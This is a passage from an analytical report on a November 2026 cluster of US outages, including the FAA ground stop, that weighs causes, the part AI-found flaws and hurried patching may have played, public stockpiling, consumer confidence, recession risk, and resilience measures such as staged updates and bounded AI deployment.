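The official explanation changed several times. On the first night, officials blamed old technology, according to *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026). The next day, Duffy said the cause was either "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment". By 15 November the FAA had found that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds were flooding its network. It suspected a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where its contractor L3Harris had been installing a new device. The network became stable again once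 L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites.

On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fibre. The next day the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that there had been a "bad installation and a bad configuration". According to Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, Bedford added that these had exposed a design flaw that nobody had noticed until three elements coincided.

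Most of these accounts are compatible. A badly configured device could start a flood, an incompatible router could make it worse, and old equipment could then fail under the load. The companies disagree mainly about blame. The device came from Juniper, which belongs to Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), and HPE said the device had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. Funk reported that L3Harris had asked the maker of the new routers to change their software. HPE told Burke's publication that it did not make the router that needed the change.

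Each party also has a financial interest. L3Harris holds a contract worth at least $1.7 billion to upgrade the network, and HPE sells the equipment. After the failure, Duffy nearly doubled a funding request to Congress, to $50 billion. Emphasizing the equipment's age supports that request, though lawmakers pointed out that the FAA had not yet spent the $12.5 billion they approved last year, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

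Officials said technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble, but that record does not rule out a small risk in each installation. If one installation in 1,000 set off a flood, the chance of completing 68 without one would still be 93%. The FAA has about 1,500 lines left to convert from copper to fibre. If each conversion carried the same risk, the chance of at least one more flood would be 78%. The FAA has reduced the danger by switching off the function involved on more than 60 similar devices and pausing new installations.

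The counts of affected flights differ because they measure different things. The FAA counted 12,462 cancellations but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them, while Burke gives nearly 10,000. Konkel's figure of more than 10,000 is for delays on the first day, and some of those flights may later have been cancelled. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million passengers, with delays and cancellations over three days. That is about 83 passengers a flight, a plausible average for a mix of large and small aircraft.

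### Did AI cause the outages?

No company or official has said that AI caused any of the seven failures. Microsoft denied that its outage came from "AI / agents". At the FAA, a human technician installed the device, and Funk reports that the technician had done the same work many times. The agency had a similar failure in 2009, long before modern AI. According to government investigators, a technician misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights.

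AI is harder to rule out at JPMorgan and Apple. A "software bug" could be a mistake by a programmer or by a coding agent, and neither company has said who wrote the faulty code. But this is not evidence that AI was to blame, since banks had software bugs for decades before coding agents existed.

The known causes suggest that the outages were separate, despite the claim that they had a common origin. Nobody has found a connection between Microsoft's network fix and a radio facility in Arkansas. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link or of an attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee on 18 November that the outages were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes".

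But real cyberattacks made these denials harder to believe. Attackers had hit so many organisations in October that people called the month "Black October". An anonymous source told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that an intruder had also breached an unclassified CIA system. The FBI was investigating an apparent breach of a crime database. The White House removed the national cyber director in the same week as Clayton's testimony, according to *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages* (Ma, 2026). Someone who knew all this could reasonably wonder whether officials would admit to an attack, even without evidence that one had caused the outages.

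### The rush to patch

AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages by finding security flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and officials urged organisations to update it. A published patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Google reported in November that hackers now use language models to do this. Organisations may therefore be attacked if they spend a month testing a patch, but they may break their own systems if they install it immediately.

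Clayton told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said its network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts can be true, since technicians often install patches during planned maintenance. If Clayton was right, AI contributed to the NSA failure by finding flaws that people then hurried to fix, but no AI system malfunctioned.

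*Should you stock up to prepare for outages?* (Ma, 2026) reports that officials suggested hurried patching explained the outages in general. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the NSA's failure, the only one of the seven that officials specifically linked to the patching. The FAA's contractor was replacing copper wire, which had nothing to do with PHP. Microsoft began deploying its network fix over the summer, months before the PHP alert, though it has not said what the fix was for. The explanations from JPMorgan, United, Apple and Marriott are too vague to show whether patching was the cause.

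On 17 November, American cyber authorities urged organisations to install a fix for a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language. The alert came too late to explain most of that week's outages. The security start-up Calif said it had used AI to help find the flaw. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is still better at exploiting bugs than at creating patches for them. If so, the pressure to patch quickly is likely to continue.

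Hurried patching could cause a cluster of outages even if no fault spread from one organisation to another. Suppose 500 large organisations each install a patch. If careful testing keeps the chance of a serious outage at each to one in 1,000, the patch causes an average of 0.5 outages. If they all rush to install it within two weeks and the chance rises to one in 200, the average rises to 2.5 outages in those two weeks. These would be separate failures in Clayton's sense, but they would be correlated because the same alert made all of them more likely.

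### How surprising was the cluster?

An official at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) said that nothing on this scale had happened before "in this many sectors this close together". Two officials there had trouble believing it was a coincidence. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for events that happen independently and at a steady average rate, can show how surprised they should have been. If there are m outages in an average week, the chance of exactly k in a given week is

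P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

If only failures as disruptive as those at Microsoft, the FAA and JPMorgan count as major, and the country normally has six a year, the weekly average (m) is about 0.115. The chance of three or more in a given week is then 0.023%. If any outage at a famous company or federal agency counts, and there are normally two a week, the chance of seven or more in a given week is 0.45%.

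| What counts as an outage | Number that week | Assumed normal rate | Chance in a given week | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most disruptive | 3 | 6 a year | 0.023% | 82 years |
| The same, at double the rate | 3 | 12 a year | 0.17% | 11 years |
| Any at a famous company or agency | 7 | 2 a week | 0.45% | 4 years |
| The same, at double the rate | 7 | 4 a week | 11% | 9 weeks |

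Depending on the definition, the same week can thus look like a once-in-a-lifetime event or one that happens once every four years. People tend to choose the definition after the event. Marriott's login trouble would probably have attracted little attention in a quiet month, but after the ground stop people saw it as part of a pattern.

Counting by calendar week makes clusters look even rarer, because people would have been just as alarmed by seven outages between a Thursday and the following Wednesday. If any seven-day stretch counts, the wait for a cluster at normal rates falls from 82 years to about 29 under the strict definition, and from four years to a little over one under the broad definition.

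Shared pressure to patch has an even larger effect. If it doubles the average rate from two outages a week to four, a week with seven or more becomes 24 times as likely.

These rates are assumptions, and nobody keeps an agreed national count of major outages. The ground stop's rate can be estimated from a known count, since it was only the third nationwide one in 25 years. That gives about a 0.23% chance of one in any given week, so it was rare whatever else failed. The calculation can't show whether the cluster was due to chance or hurried patching. A better test would be to check whether outages over the following months were more common among organisations that had just installed urgent patches.

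### What people bought

Walmart said customers were buying more propane, bottled water and camping gear after the outages (Mion, 2026, *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages*). CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* (2026) also lists generators and canned goods.

The most widely quoted figure is for Costco, a chain of warehouse stores. The research firm Mizuho estimated that Costco's American sales, excluding new shops, were 11–12% higher than a year before, compared with growth of 6–7% earlier in the month. Mizuho's analyst David Bellinger attributed the surge in emergency purchases partly to the Microsoft outage and the ground stop. But Twin Cities News Talk's *Tech Outages Spur Panic Buying At Costco* (2026) dates the 11–12% rise to the last week of October, well over a week before Microsoft's services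 failed, so the November outages can't have caused it.

Some of the worry therefore began before the outages. The wave of cyberattacks had come in October, and a Pentagon plan to let military bases run for 90 days without outside supplies was already in the news. The outages may have kept the buying going, since Mizuho forecast growth of more than 10% for November as a whole, but Costco was not due to report its results until 10 December.

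The October rise was also modest. If sales would otherwise have grown by 6.5% and instead grew by 11.5%, customers spent about 4.7% more than expected, as if one customer in 21 had spent twice as much as usual. By comparison, during the British run on petrol in 2021, the average station sold more than twice its normal amount on the worst day.

A rush on particular products may not show up in an average. Of 26 expensive generators that Mizuho tracked on Costco's website, 21 had sold out. This suggests strong demand, but it does not show how many people were worried. Shops stock far fewer generators than tins of soup, so a few thousand buyers might clear the website's stock while most customers bought nothing unusual.

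The evidence of a rush for cash is weaker still. The headline of Ma's article about FEMA refers to "officials" withdrawing extra cash, but the article describes only one who did. The other official had received many questions from former classmates about whether to prepare for an emergency. National figures for cash-machine withdrawals, or reports of machines running empty, would be much better evidence of a rush than one official's withdrawal.

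### The blackout that did not come

The most alarming rumours concerned electricity, which had not failed. TikTok videos warned that a 90-day national blackout would begin on 17 November. Someone altered footage of a news conference on 9 November so that President Trump seemed to announce the blackout. Watford cites the fact-checker PolitiFact, which found that the account sharing the video also urged viewers to buy cryptocurrency before the blackout.

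Coincidences made the story more believable. The government tested its emergency alert system on television and radio on 17 November, the same day as the failures at Apple, Marriott and the NSA, though officials had announced the test in September. The figure of 90 days also matched the Pentagon's plan for its bases. A few European governments were advising their citizens to keep emergency supplies, which left some Americans unsure whether to do the same.

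FEMA replied on Facebook that "there is no secret emergency happening here". Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said Americans did not need to stockpile. Other messages were less clear. Vice President JD Vance said there was no need to rush out for food and water, but added that "you have to be prepared for everything". On CNN, Clayton answered a question about stocking up by praising Americans' resilience during COVID, when many shoppers had found empty shelves. The interviewer immediately asked whether something similar was coming, and Clayton said it was not.

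Clayton advised viewers to prepare by knowing that organisations would upgrade their systems and that services might be interrupted. The advice was honest, but it left out which services might fail and for how long. A household that heard it could reasonably decide to buy a few extra tins of food and bottles of water, which many governments recommend even in ordinary times.

Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami who studies conspiracy theories, warned against treating viral posts as evidence of what the public believes. People share videos because they find them funny or absurd, not only because they believe them. A representative poll asking whether people expected a blackout, and whether they had bought anything because of it, would measure lost confidence much better than view counts do.

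### Consumer confidence rose while shares fell

Consumer confidence rose that month in the main surveys. The University of Michigan's index rose 3.5 points to a final reading of 51.5, according to APA's *Michigan-Konsumklima steigt auf 51,5 Punkte* (2026). Joanne Hsu, the head of the survey, said cheaper petrol had brought some relief to households with little or moderate wealth. The index of the Conference Board, a business research group, rose much more, from 91.9 to 103.3, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Consumer Confidence Came Roaring Back in November, Conference Board Says* (2026).

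The November reading is a weaker test because many of the answers in it were given before the outages began. Michigan had already published a preliminary figure of 51.0 before the first outage. If half of the interviews took place after that figure was compiled, their average must have been about 52, which would mean that confidence was still rising. But some of those later interviews may also have taken place before 12 November.

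December's preliminary reading is more useful because the interviews probably took place after most or all of the outages. It rose again, to 55.7, according to Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026), though confidence was still fairly low by historical standards. A separate Florida index stayed at 69.1 in November, and people's willingness to spend had fallen for five months in a row, according to the University of Florida's *Florida consumer sentiment holds steady* (2026). That decline began long before the outages.

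The midterm elections make all these surveys harder to interpret. The Conference Board's economist thought the end of election uncertainty might have driven the rise, and Econbrowser found that Republicans' expectations moved in the opposite direction from those of Democrats and independents. For example, the outages could have lowered Michigan's December index by two points while the election and cheaper petrol raised it by six. So the surveys can rule out a large collapse in confidence, but not a small effect.

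They also cover household finances and the economy, not whether people expect their bank or airline to work. Someone could be pleased about petrol prices and hopeful about finding a better job, and still buy a generator. Rising consumer confidence is therefore good evidence against an immediate slump in spending, but weaker evidence that people still trusted the services.

The stock market, by contrast, had by 21 November suffered some of its worst declines since the early days of the pandemic. Ma attributed them to fears that the end of the AI boom would hurt the wider economy. Those fears were about whether investors had paid too much for AI companies, not whether AI systems would break essential services. The selling had also begun before the outages. On 7 November, Ehsan (2026) already described a "brutal selloff" in *Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says*.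 The outages may have made investors more nervous, but there is no good reason to think they caused the fall.

### How far the chain went

Failures clearly cascaded within individual services. Messages from one or two sites disrupted air traffic centres across the country, and airlines then spent days moving aircraft and crews back to where they were needed. The backup lines did not prevent this because the problem reached them too.

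JPMorgan's failure spread less far. Customers of other banks had delays when they sent money to or from Chase, including through Zelle, a payment service that many American banks share. Bank of America and Citigroup reported no problems with their own services, and Zelle's operator said its network was working, so payments that didn't involve Chase should have been unaffected. There is also no evidence that the failures spread between sectors, for example from Microsoft to air traffic control or from the FAA to the banks.

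The most damaging loss of confidence came when government officials stopped trusting the air traffic network. Halting departures was a sensible precaution, but it was also what grounded thousands of aircraft. The later decision to pause installations of the Juniper device was much less disruptive because it withdrew only the suspect equipment and let flights continue.

The public's reaction did not make any of the outages worse, because buying bottled water or generators puts no extra load on email servers or air traffic networks. The power grid, which people seemed most afraid of losing, kept working throughout.

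JPMorgan's customers could have done more harm, by withdrawing their money. On 16 November some of them saw a message saying that services were unavailable and asking them to try again later. The bank quickly blamed a software bug and said it was working to restore services by the end of the day, so customers had an ordinary explanation and only a few hours to wait. If the message had still been there on Friday, moving their money to another bank would have seemed much more reasonable.

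## From disruption to economic downturn

None of the American outages of November 2026 came close to causing a recession, a fall in output that spreads across an economy and lasts for months. A short outage can cause a recession only if people and firms still spend, pay or lend less after the service returns.

Economists usually measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces. In *Recession*, Claessens and Kose describe 122 recessions in 21 advanced economies between 1960 and 2007. These recessions typically lasted about a year and reduced GDP by 2%, or by close to 5% in severe cases. The Conference Board gives a median fall of 2.3% for American recessions.

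### Four channels

An outage can reduce output in four ways, which work at different speeds.

| Channel | When it starts | When it normally ends |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | At once | When the service returns |
| Shortages of inputs or cash | After days or weeks, as stocks and savings run out | When deliveries and sales resume |
| Postponed spending | Within days or weeks | When people feel confident about the future again |
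| Frozen payments or credit | Within hours for payments, or days for credit | When banks are able and willing to pay and lend |

Lost output is the most visible cost, but it is limited. Even if a whole country stopped work for a day, it would lose only 0.27% of a year's GDP, and it would later recover some of that. Factories can run extra shifts to catch up, though restaurants cannot make up the meals they didn't sell.

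Shortages take longer to develop. A car plant with two days' supply of seats can keep working through a one-day failure at its supplier, but not a three-day one. Firms can also run out of money, because rent and wages fall due even when there are no sales. The JPMorgan Chase Institute reported in 2016 that the median small American business had enough cash to cover 27 days of its usual outgoings. A three-day outage would not bankrupt that business, though it might bankrupt one that was already struggling. Its customers would probably go to a competitor, so the economy would lose less than the owner did.

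Postponed spending can cost more than the outage. Suppose one household in 50 is worried enough to put off buying a £20,000 car for a year. Spending falls by an average of £400 per household, or nearly five days' spending for a household that spends £600 a week. Car dealers may then lay off staff, who cut their own spending.

Frozen payments harm firms whose own systems still work. If a builder's customer cannot pay a £100,000 bill because the customer's bank is down, the builder may be unable to pay for timber. Banks that can't tell which firms will be paid may stop lending to all of them, including the sound ones.

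Lost output and shortages normally shrink once engineers restore the service, and a sound firm that runs short of cash can borrow from a bank until its sales recover. Postponed spending and frozen credit can last for months because they depend on what people expect and whom they trust, and only these two can plausibly turn a few days of disruption into a recession. Frozen credit also makes a cash shortage far more dangerous, since firms that would have borrowed for a week may have to close.

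### What past outages cost

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 gives the best evidence on how much missed spending people make up after a disruption. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* used the Spanish bank's records of card payments and cash withdrawals to compare mainland spending in shops with spending on a normal Monday and in places that still had power, including the islands. Total spending in Spain fell 34% that day, but people made up more than half of the loss over the next two days, leaving a net loss of 15% of a day's household spending.

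Household spending makes up about 55% of Spain's GDP, so the blackout cost about 8% of one day's GDP. That is less than €400 million, or about 0.02% of a year's output. The calculation assumes that exports, investment and government spending did not change. The estimate could be too high, because the bank could not see purchases people made with cash they already had.

Other Spanish records also show a rebound. In BBVA Research's *The blackout in real time* (2025), card spending in the affected areas fell 41 percentage points below normal, and then spending was 14% above normal on the Tuesday and 37% above on the Wednesday. The baseline was the same weekday in April 2024, so a year's growth and shopping before the 1 May holiday may explain some of the rise. In *The April 28 blackout in daily sales*, the Spanish tax agency (Agencia Tributaria) also found unusually high company sales the day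 after. The agency warned against quick estimates because invoices arrive late and the result depends on what sales would have been without the blackout.

The Spanish government's early estimate was higher than CaixaBank's, at up to €800 million. Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025) reported that half of this upper limit came from lost consumption and half from industry, which CaixaBank had left out.

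| Outage | Estimated cost | Share of a year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, April 2025, CaixaBank Research | Under €400 million | About 0.02% |
| Spain, April 2025, government's upper limit | €800 million | About 0.05% |
| Blackout of August 2003, United States only | $4–10 billion | 0.03–0.09% |
| British air traffic control, August 2023 | £75–100 million | 0.003–0.004% |
| All American power cuts in an average year | $26–219 billion | 0.1–1.2% |

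The figures for 2003 come from the American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout. The last row gives the range of five studies listed in *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), published by the insurance market Lloyd's. The range is wide partly because some studies covered only industry and one covered only power cuts caused by weather. The main report, *Business Blackout* (2015), attributes about two thirds of the annual cost to interruptions of five minutes or less. These losses are large but do not cause recessions, because they recur every year and normal output already reflects them.

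A recession costs far more than any single outage in the table. If output falls steadily over a year to 2% below its peak, the economy produces about 1% less that year than if output had stayed at the peak. In Spain, that loss would equal the cost of about 46 blackouts like the one in 2025.

One long blackout would reach that total sooner, because people could not catch up the next day. If household spending fell by 34% throughout the blackout, each day would cost about 19% of daily GDP, and the total would be reached in 20 days. Factory shutdowns would shorten that time. A blackout of several weeks could therefore do as much damage as a recession.

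### When a large bank cannot pay

Cremades, Esandi and Pérez (2025) found in *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* that retail payments fell sharply, mainly because shops and firms without backup power could not trade. The core payment systems kept working on their own backups, so the blackout hardly tested what happens when payments between banks freeze.

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) simulates a failure at a large American bank. The three economists, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, which carried an average of $2.85 trillion a day that year. For each day, they removed all the payments sent by one of the five most active banks and calculated how much money the other banks would have had that evening.

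The disabled bank could still receive money, because Fedwire credits an account when the sender's instruction arrives, even if the recipient's computers are down. This drained money from the other banks. The researchers counted another bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves were more than two standard deviations below their average for the previous 30 days. For example, a bank that averages $10 billion with a standard deviation of $1 billion would be impaired below $8 billion, so losing $2.5 billion in expected payments would be enough.

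On average, only 6% of institutions became impaired, but they held 38% of bank assets, not counting the bank that was hit. The share is high because the largest banks mostly pay one another. In the journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), the share of assets is 31%.

In this study, an impaired bank is short of reserves but not bankrupt, and it could often borrow or sell assets the same day. The result therefore shows how far a shortage of money could spread rather than how many banks would fail.

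Eisenbach and colleagues also let banks respond by holding back their own payments. This increased the number of impaired banks only slightly, but the payments withheld could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. Comparing the amount with GDP overstates the disruption, because Fedwire carries far more money than the economy produces. The same amount is only about 5% of Fedwire's daily traffic.

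Two other simulations are more worrying. When the failure lasted five days, the average shortfall across the system grew from $122 billion to $1 trillion. When a company that served several large and medium-sized banks failed, banks holding 60% of assets became impaired because they all lost the same service at once.

None of these simulations includes help from the Federal Reserve, which has coped with similar failures. In November 1985, a software error stopped the Bank of New York from passing on government securities, but it still had to pay for those it received. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 damaged banks' communications, the Federal Reserve again lent heavily, and payments recovered.

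Such loans replace missing money but cannot repair lost records. If a bank has lost its record of which customers have paid, a builder will not be able to find out whether the £100,000 has arrived, even if the bank is lent $20 billion. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that officials might then have to close banks temporarily while engineers rebuild the data. One bank's failure would threaten the wider economy only if payments stayed frozen for many days or the records were badly damaged.

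### The Lloyd's scenarios

Lloyd's has published much larger figures for a long blackout and for an attack on payments. These figures are not forecasts. They come from scenarios it developed with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to help insurers prepare for extreme events. Insurers at Lloyd's sell cover against cyberattacks, so Lloyd's has a commercial reason to publicise such losses.

In *Business Blackout*, hackers damage 50 generators and cut power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. The scenario has three versions.

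| Time until 90% of power returns | Direct losses | Assumed fall in confidence | GDP lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $61 billion | 5% | $243 billion |
| 3 weeks | $130 billion | 10% | $544 billion |
| 4 weeks | $223 billion | 20% | $1,024 billion |

The GDP losses add up over several years to between 1.3% and 5.6% of one year's American output at the time. Output returns to its expected path before the end of the third year.

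Direct losses make up only about a quarter of the total. To estimate them, the researchers multiplied the missing electricity by what it was worth to each industry, using a survey of 267 business locations in Austria. The values covered outages of up to 48 hours, so the researchers used the 48-hour value for longer blackouts. They considered this cautious because the cost per hour had been falling with time. But the hourly cost could rise again after several days, when generators run out of diesel and firms run out of cash.

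The rest of the total comes from an economic model that depends on the strong assumptions that exports from the blacked-out region stop and household consumption there falls by half. The region has 29.5% of the American population, and in the mildest version it loses the equivalent of 3.78 full days of power. Halving its consumption for that long reduces national consumption over three months by 0.61%.

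Spain's experience suggests 50% is too high for a short blackout. With Spain's net loss of 15% instead, the fall would be only 0.18%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Spaniards shopped normally until after midday and could catch up the next day. A 50% loss is more plausible in a two-week blackout.

The falls in confidence are also assumptions. The researchers chose 5%, 10% and 20% and put them into the model with the other shocks, so the totals can't be evidence that a blackout would damage confidence that much. The scenario does include a realistic loss of confidence among operators. Power companies hesitate to reconnect even undamaged generators until they know what destroyed the others, which prolongs the blackout.

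In its scenario of an attack on payment systems, Lloyd's (2023) put the worldwide loss at $3.5 trillion over five years. This is a weighted average of three cases, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The mildest case has 84% of the combined probability, so if such an attack happened, a loss of $2.2 trillion would be much more likely than one of $3.5 trillion.

It is unclear whether Lloyd's probabilities are annual or cover five years. Lloyd's gives the mildest case a 3.32% chance of happening in the next five years but also describes it as a one-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance of happening in any five years. Lloyd's multiplied the smaller probabilities, such as 3.32%, by the losses to get an expected loss of $140 billion, but on a methodology page it also calls this kind of figure an "average annual loss". If the probabilities are annual, the expected loss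 over five years is nearly five times as large.

### How much does uncertainty matter?

Research on uncertainty is a better guide to the size of the confidence channel than the percentages Lloyd's assumed. Uncertainty can reduce investment even when firms expect the same profit on average. Suppose a firm is considering a machine that costs £1 million, cannot be resold, and will earn either £1.2 million or £1 million, with equal odds. Buying it now brings an average profit of £100,000. The firm could wait a year to learn which it will earn, but would lose £100,000 in sales. Waiting brings an average profit of only £50,000, so the firm buys now.

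Now suppose repeated blackouts widen the possible earnings to either £1.5 million or £700,000. The average profit from buying now is still £100,000. But an owner who waits can avoid the bad outcome and has an even chance of making £400,000, for an average profit of £200,000. So the owner waits, and the machine's manufacturer loses a sale this year.

In *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks* (2009), the economist Nicholas Bloom studied jumps in stock-market volatility after events such as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. American industrial production fell by about 1% within four months as firms postponed plans, then recovered as they went ahead with them. This is much milder than a typical recession, in which industrial production falls by more than GDP does.

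*Really Uncertain Business Cycles* (Bloom and colleagues, 2018) found a larger effect. In its model of the economy, a rise in uncertainty reduced GDP by about 2.5%, enough for an ordinary recession. But the model matched how consumers behave in a recession only when the researchers added bad news about the economy itself. The rise in uncertainty was also large, of the kind that comes with major crises. An outage of a few hours with a known cause would create far less uncertainty.

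Low confidence can also result from a downturn rather than cause it. If a factory closes because its customers have gone bankrupt, its workers will probably report feeling pessimistic in surveys, and they will spend less. Their pessimism then seems to predict the fall in spending, although making them more optimistic would not restore their wages. Robert Barsky and Eric Sims concluded in 2012 that changes in American consumer confidence mostly reflect news about the economy's real prospects rather than baseless swings of mood.

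In a 2021 paper, Sydney Ludvigson, Sai Ma and Serena Ng found that uncertainty about the wider economy often rises in response to a recession, while uncertainty about financial markets is more likely to help cause one. An outage that made people doubt the value of banks or shares would therefore be more likely to contribute to a recession than one that only lowered their mood.

The clearest sign that an outage had reduced confidence would be lower spending by people who had not lost service or income. If households in Seville stopped buying cars after a blackout in Barcelona, lost wages could not easily explain it. Spain's quick rebound after the 2025 blackout suggests that any such effect was small, though some people may have withdrawn extra cash as a precaution.

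### A failure that discredits AI

An AI failure could also cause a downturn by lowering the value of AI companies, even if the disrupted service returned within an hour. If investors decided that AI was too unreliable for important work, these companies' shares would fall, possibly within minutes, and their customers might cancel orders. Investment would probably take months to fall, because firms have already signed contracts for chips and buildings.

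American growth relies heavily on AI. Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% between July and September, and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4%. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). If that investment had stayed flat, the economy would still have grown by about 2%, so AI investment would have to shrink a lot to cause a recession directly.

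Even a sharp fall might damage the United States less than Slok's figure suggests, because many of the chips and computers come from abroad. GDP counts investment but subtracts imports, so cancelling a $1 million server from Taiwan lowers both by $1 million and leaves American GDP unchanged. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI-related investment and imports had roughly equal and opposite effects on recent growth. Its figures do not separate the construction of data centres and power stations, where American workers would lose more. Countries that export chips would also suffer.

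A fall in share prices may be the bigger danger. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker attributes strong growth in consumer spending to gains on shares, and warns that a collapse of the AI bubble would hurt the economy. If American households lost $10 trillion on shares and cut spending by three cents for every dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion, or about 1% of GDP. Baker also argues that AI is drawing construction workers away from other projects. Some could return to building offices or houses after a bust, though high mortgage rates might delay this.

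Debt would make a collapse more dangerous, because losses could weaken lenders and freeze credit. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warned that AI companies are borrowing more while their valuations depend on very ambitious profit forecasts. It added that circular financing, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases, makes it hard to tell how much demand is real. According to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026), the bank feared that "a shift in the AI narrative" could cause prices to fall abruptly.

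The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026) reported that the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said European households were increasingly exposed through investment funds. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reported that policymakers at the Federal Reserve also raised AI as a risk to financial stability. Some of them were considering a half-point rise in interest rates in December. A central bank fighting inflation may be slower to cut rates if a downturn starts.

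These warnings are good evidence that a fall in AI shares could hurt the economy, but not that a failed power grid or payment system would cause such a fall. *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports worries about financing and competition from cheaper AI models as possible triggers. The European Central Bank treats cyberattacks and reliance on a few technology providers as a separate risk to firms and public authorities. The share falls of November 2026 also began before that month's outages.

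Investors may also blame one company and keep investing in the rest of the industry. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value in the weeks after its faulty update in 2024, but customers did not abandon security software, and the shares recovered within about six months. An AI failure would be more likely to hurt the whole industry if several developers' models made the same mistake, or if regulators suspended a model that thousands of companies relied on. A suspension would give investors reason to expect similar ones elsewhere.

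## Preventing simultaneous failure

When one control system fails, neighbouring systems can often take over its work, so engineers try hardest to stop many from failing together. They can release updates in stages, use software from different suppliers, limit what an AI system may do on its own, separate networks, and make sure staff can still work by hand. Governments have begun to require some of these measures. No measure guards against every cause of failure, and some make small failures more common.

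### Updates in stages

A staged update goes first to perhaps 1% of computers, then to 10%, and to the rest only if the earlier groups keep working. If a faulty file crashes every computer that receives it, an operator with a million computers loses 10,000 instead of all of them. Staging would have limited the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, which was released without it. Automatic rollback adds a further safeguard by restoring the old version if errors rise.

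The first group has to be large and varied. If a fault crashes only one computer in 2,000, there is a 95% chance that no computer in a group of 100 will crash, but less than a 1% chance in a group of 10,000. Even a large group may not reveal a fault that needs a rare trigger, such as the single flight plan that stopped Britain's flight-planning program in 2023.

Rollback fails if a broken computer can no longer receive the old version, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. A computer can avoid this by keeping its last working version and returning to it after, say, three failed starts. The main drawback of staging updates is delay, because attackers can exploit the old flaw on every computer that has not yet been updated.

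### Two products instead of one

If a power company runs the same product in all ten of its control rooms, a design fault that stops the product in 1% of weeks will make all ten fail together. The company could move five of the rooms to another supplier's product, but that product might fail in 2% of weeks because it has fewer users to find its bugs.

| Arrangement | Weeks with any failure | Weeks in which all ten fail | Average wait for a total failure |
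|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 1% | 1% | 2 years |
| Two products | 3% | 0.02% | 96 years |
| Two products that share a hidden supplier | 3.2% | 0.22% | 9 years |

With two products, a total failure is 50 times rarer, but the company has some kind of failure three times as often. It also pays for two contracts and two kinds of training, and its staff know each product less well. Leaving those drawbacks aside, the second product is worth having if losing all ten control rooms does more than about three times as much harm as losing five. That is plausible for a power grid, where the five working control rooms might take over some of the others' work. It is less plausible for ten separate waterworks that cannot help one another, since losing all ten would be only about twice as bad as losing five.

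The last row of the table assumes that both products store data with the same cloud company, which fails in 0.2% of weeks. That one dependency removes most of the benefit, and the power company may not know about it. According to *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, the tools for listing an AI product's components are immature. The review also cites evidence that some vendors do not disclose which models their products contain. Even complete lists would not reveal that two different models tend to make the same mistakes.

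A backup can be much simpler than the system it replaces. If the scheduling software fails, for example, a short program could start from yesterday's schedule and adjust it by fixed rules. This would waste fuel, but the program would share little code with the main system, and engineers could test it thoroughly.

### Limits on what an AI system may do alone

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" as the default for AI that could take dangerous or irreversible actions in critical infrastructure. The operator gives the AI few permissions and lets it use tools only through another program that checks each request. The operator also blocks the AI from most of the network, makes its changes reversible, and requires a person to approve risky steps. An operator might let the AI only read data at first, then give it more authority in stages.

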